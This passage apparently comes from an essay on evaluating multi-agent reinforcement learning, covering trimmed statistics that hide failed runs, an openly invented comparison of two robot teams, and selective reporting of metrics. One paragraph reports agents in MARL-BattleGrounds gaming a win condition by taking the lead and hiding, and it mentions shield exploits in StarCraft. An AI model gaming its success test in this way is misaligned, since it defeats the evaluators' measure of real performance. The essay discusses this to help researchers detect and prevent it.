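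But the low scores may be the ones an evaluator most needs to see. Suppose a method scores 10 in eight of its ten runs and 0 in the other two. Its mean is 8, but its interquartile mean is 10 because that statistic drops both zeros. A method that scores 9 in every run has a higher mean but a lower interquartile mean, so the recommended statistic ranks it below the method that sometimes fails.

*SACHI* (2026) counts robustness to "catastrophic seeds" as an advantage of the interquartile mean. This robustness is useful for describing a typical run, but a developer who can train only once would want to know that the method in this example has a one-in-five chance of producing a useless team.

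Whole tasks can disappear in the same way, because the protocol pools the scores from every task before trimming. If a method scores zero in all its runs on two tasks out of eight, those zeros make up exactly the lowest quarter of the scores, so the interquartile mean removes them all.

The full protocol partly protects against this. It includes performance profiles, which plot the share of scores above each level, so a reader would see the zeros. It also includes the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a target score. With a target of 10, the gap is 2 for the method that sometimes collapses and 1 for the steady one. The problem arises when a paper reports only the interquartile mean. Showing the ordinary mean next to a plot with one dot for each run would prevent this.

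### A sample report on two teams

Suppose two methods train pairs of robots for the storeroom, where removing the crate is again worth 10 points and moving boxes is worth up to 12. One robot can push the crate alone. Before testing, the evaluators define success as the crate leaving the room within 200 steps. They count a crate wedged in the doorway as a severe failure because a person has to free it. Each method trains ten pairs, and every pair plays 100 new episodes. The invented results below are for the two methods' teams, C and D, with 95% intervals from resampling the training runs.

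| Measure | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 200 steps (main measure) | 80% (54% to 98%) | 87% (85% to 89%) |
| Success within 150 steps | 76% | 58% |
| Success within 300 steps | 81% | 92% |
| Success rate of the worst and best runs | 10% and 98% | 81% and 92% |
| Mean return | 16.2 (13.9 to 17.8) | 13.7 (13.5 to 13.9) |
| Mean return of successes and of failures | 18 and 9 | 15 and 5 |
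| Severe failures | 18% (0% to 45%) | 2% (1% to 3%) |
| Meetings at the doorway in which the robots blocked each other | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 210 of 3,000 (7%) |
| Success of one robot with 400 steps | 85% | 70% |
| Success with a partner from another run | 41% | 79% |

The accompanying text could read as follows:

> Team D succeeded more often than team C, but the interval for C is too wide to show that D's training method is better on this measure. Eight of C's runs succeeded in 98% of episodes and the other two in 10%. Those two runs accounted for all of C's severe failures. When C succeeds, it finishes faster than D, and it has the higher success rate if the time limit is 150 steps. C's higher return comes partly from moving more boxes. On average, C's pairs did no better than one robot with the same total number of steps, while D's pairs did 17 percentage points better.

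The interquartile mean of the runs' success rates would be 98% for C and 87% for D, which reverses their order on the main measure.

The best choice depends on how the developer will use the robots, so the report has no overall winner. A developer who can train several pairs, test them and keep the best pair together should probably choose C, since 100 test episodes are easily enough to distinguish a pair that succeeds 98% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time. D is the better choice for a developer who can train only once or who will mix robots from different batches.

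### Lost information, gamed tests and selective reporting

Success rates lose information by reducing each episode to a yes-or-no outcome, and the loss can be large. If scores follow a bell curve and one team's are slightly higher, recording only whether each score is above the midpoint discards about 36% of the information about the difference, so the evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many episodes.

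A binary measure can also be useless for improving a team when success is rare. Joint success was too rare for Molinghen and colleagues' tuning program to tell better settings from worse ones, so they tuned their learning methods to maximise the exit rate, although they regard it as a poor proxy for joint success. Gross and colleagues chose a graded measure for a related reason. In two of their games, the built-in conditions for ending an episode occurred in every recorded episode, so using them to define failure would have given every testing method the same failure rate.

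These are good reasons to keep graded measures for tuning and diagnosis, as long as the report presents them under their own names.

Agents and their developers can also game a success test. For example, if a team wins by being ahead when time runs out, it can take the lead and then hide. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, a team wins only if it reaches 20 points and has more than its opponent, and a game still undecided after 300 time steps is a draw. Hiding can still help a team avoid defeat, and the agents learned to do it before the researchers added a penalty for staying at home. Process measures exposed this behavior and also showed that the agents' healers spent most of their healing on teammates at full health.

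Returns can be gamed in the same way, as happened with regrowing shields in StarCraft, so this risk is no reason to prefer them. It is better to make the test hard to anticipate. Hawili and colleagues keep the test maps out of training and draw the random seed for an entrant's games only after its training has finished. Watching a sample of successful episodes also helps, because a team that meets the written test in an unintended way still counts as a success.

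The hardest objection to answer is that a long list of measures lets researchers report whichever ones look good. *MARL-BattleGrounds* records 11,192 metrics per game. Hawili and colleagues tested 138 team-level metrics for a correlation with the strength of nine entrants. Even if none were related to strength, about seven would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the only trend that remained significant was that the weak scripted teams relied more on one class's special attack for their kills.

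They therefore describe the other trends as exploratory, including the finding that agents in stronger teams make better use of one another's abilities. The paper's conclusion, however, presents that finding as a result without calling it exploratory. *MAGIC* does not correct its significance tests, but it discloses this and calls the tests descriptive.

Correction is not enough on its own, because readers cannot correct for measures a paper never mentions. Researchers can name one main measure for each claim before the final test, label all others as secondary, and publish the record of every episode so that readers can calculate any measures the paper left out. If the plan changes, researchers can report how. *GARDEN* discloses that its researchers chose the test scenarios after pilot runs and had already looked at one of them, so readers know to give that scenario less weight.
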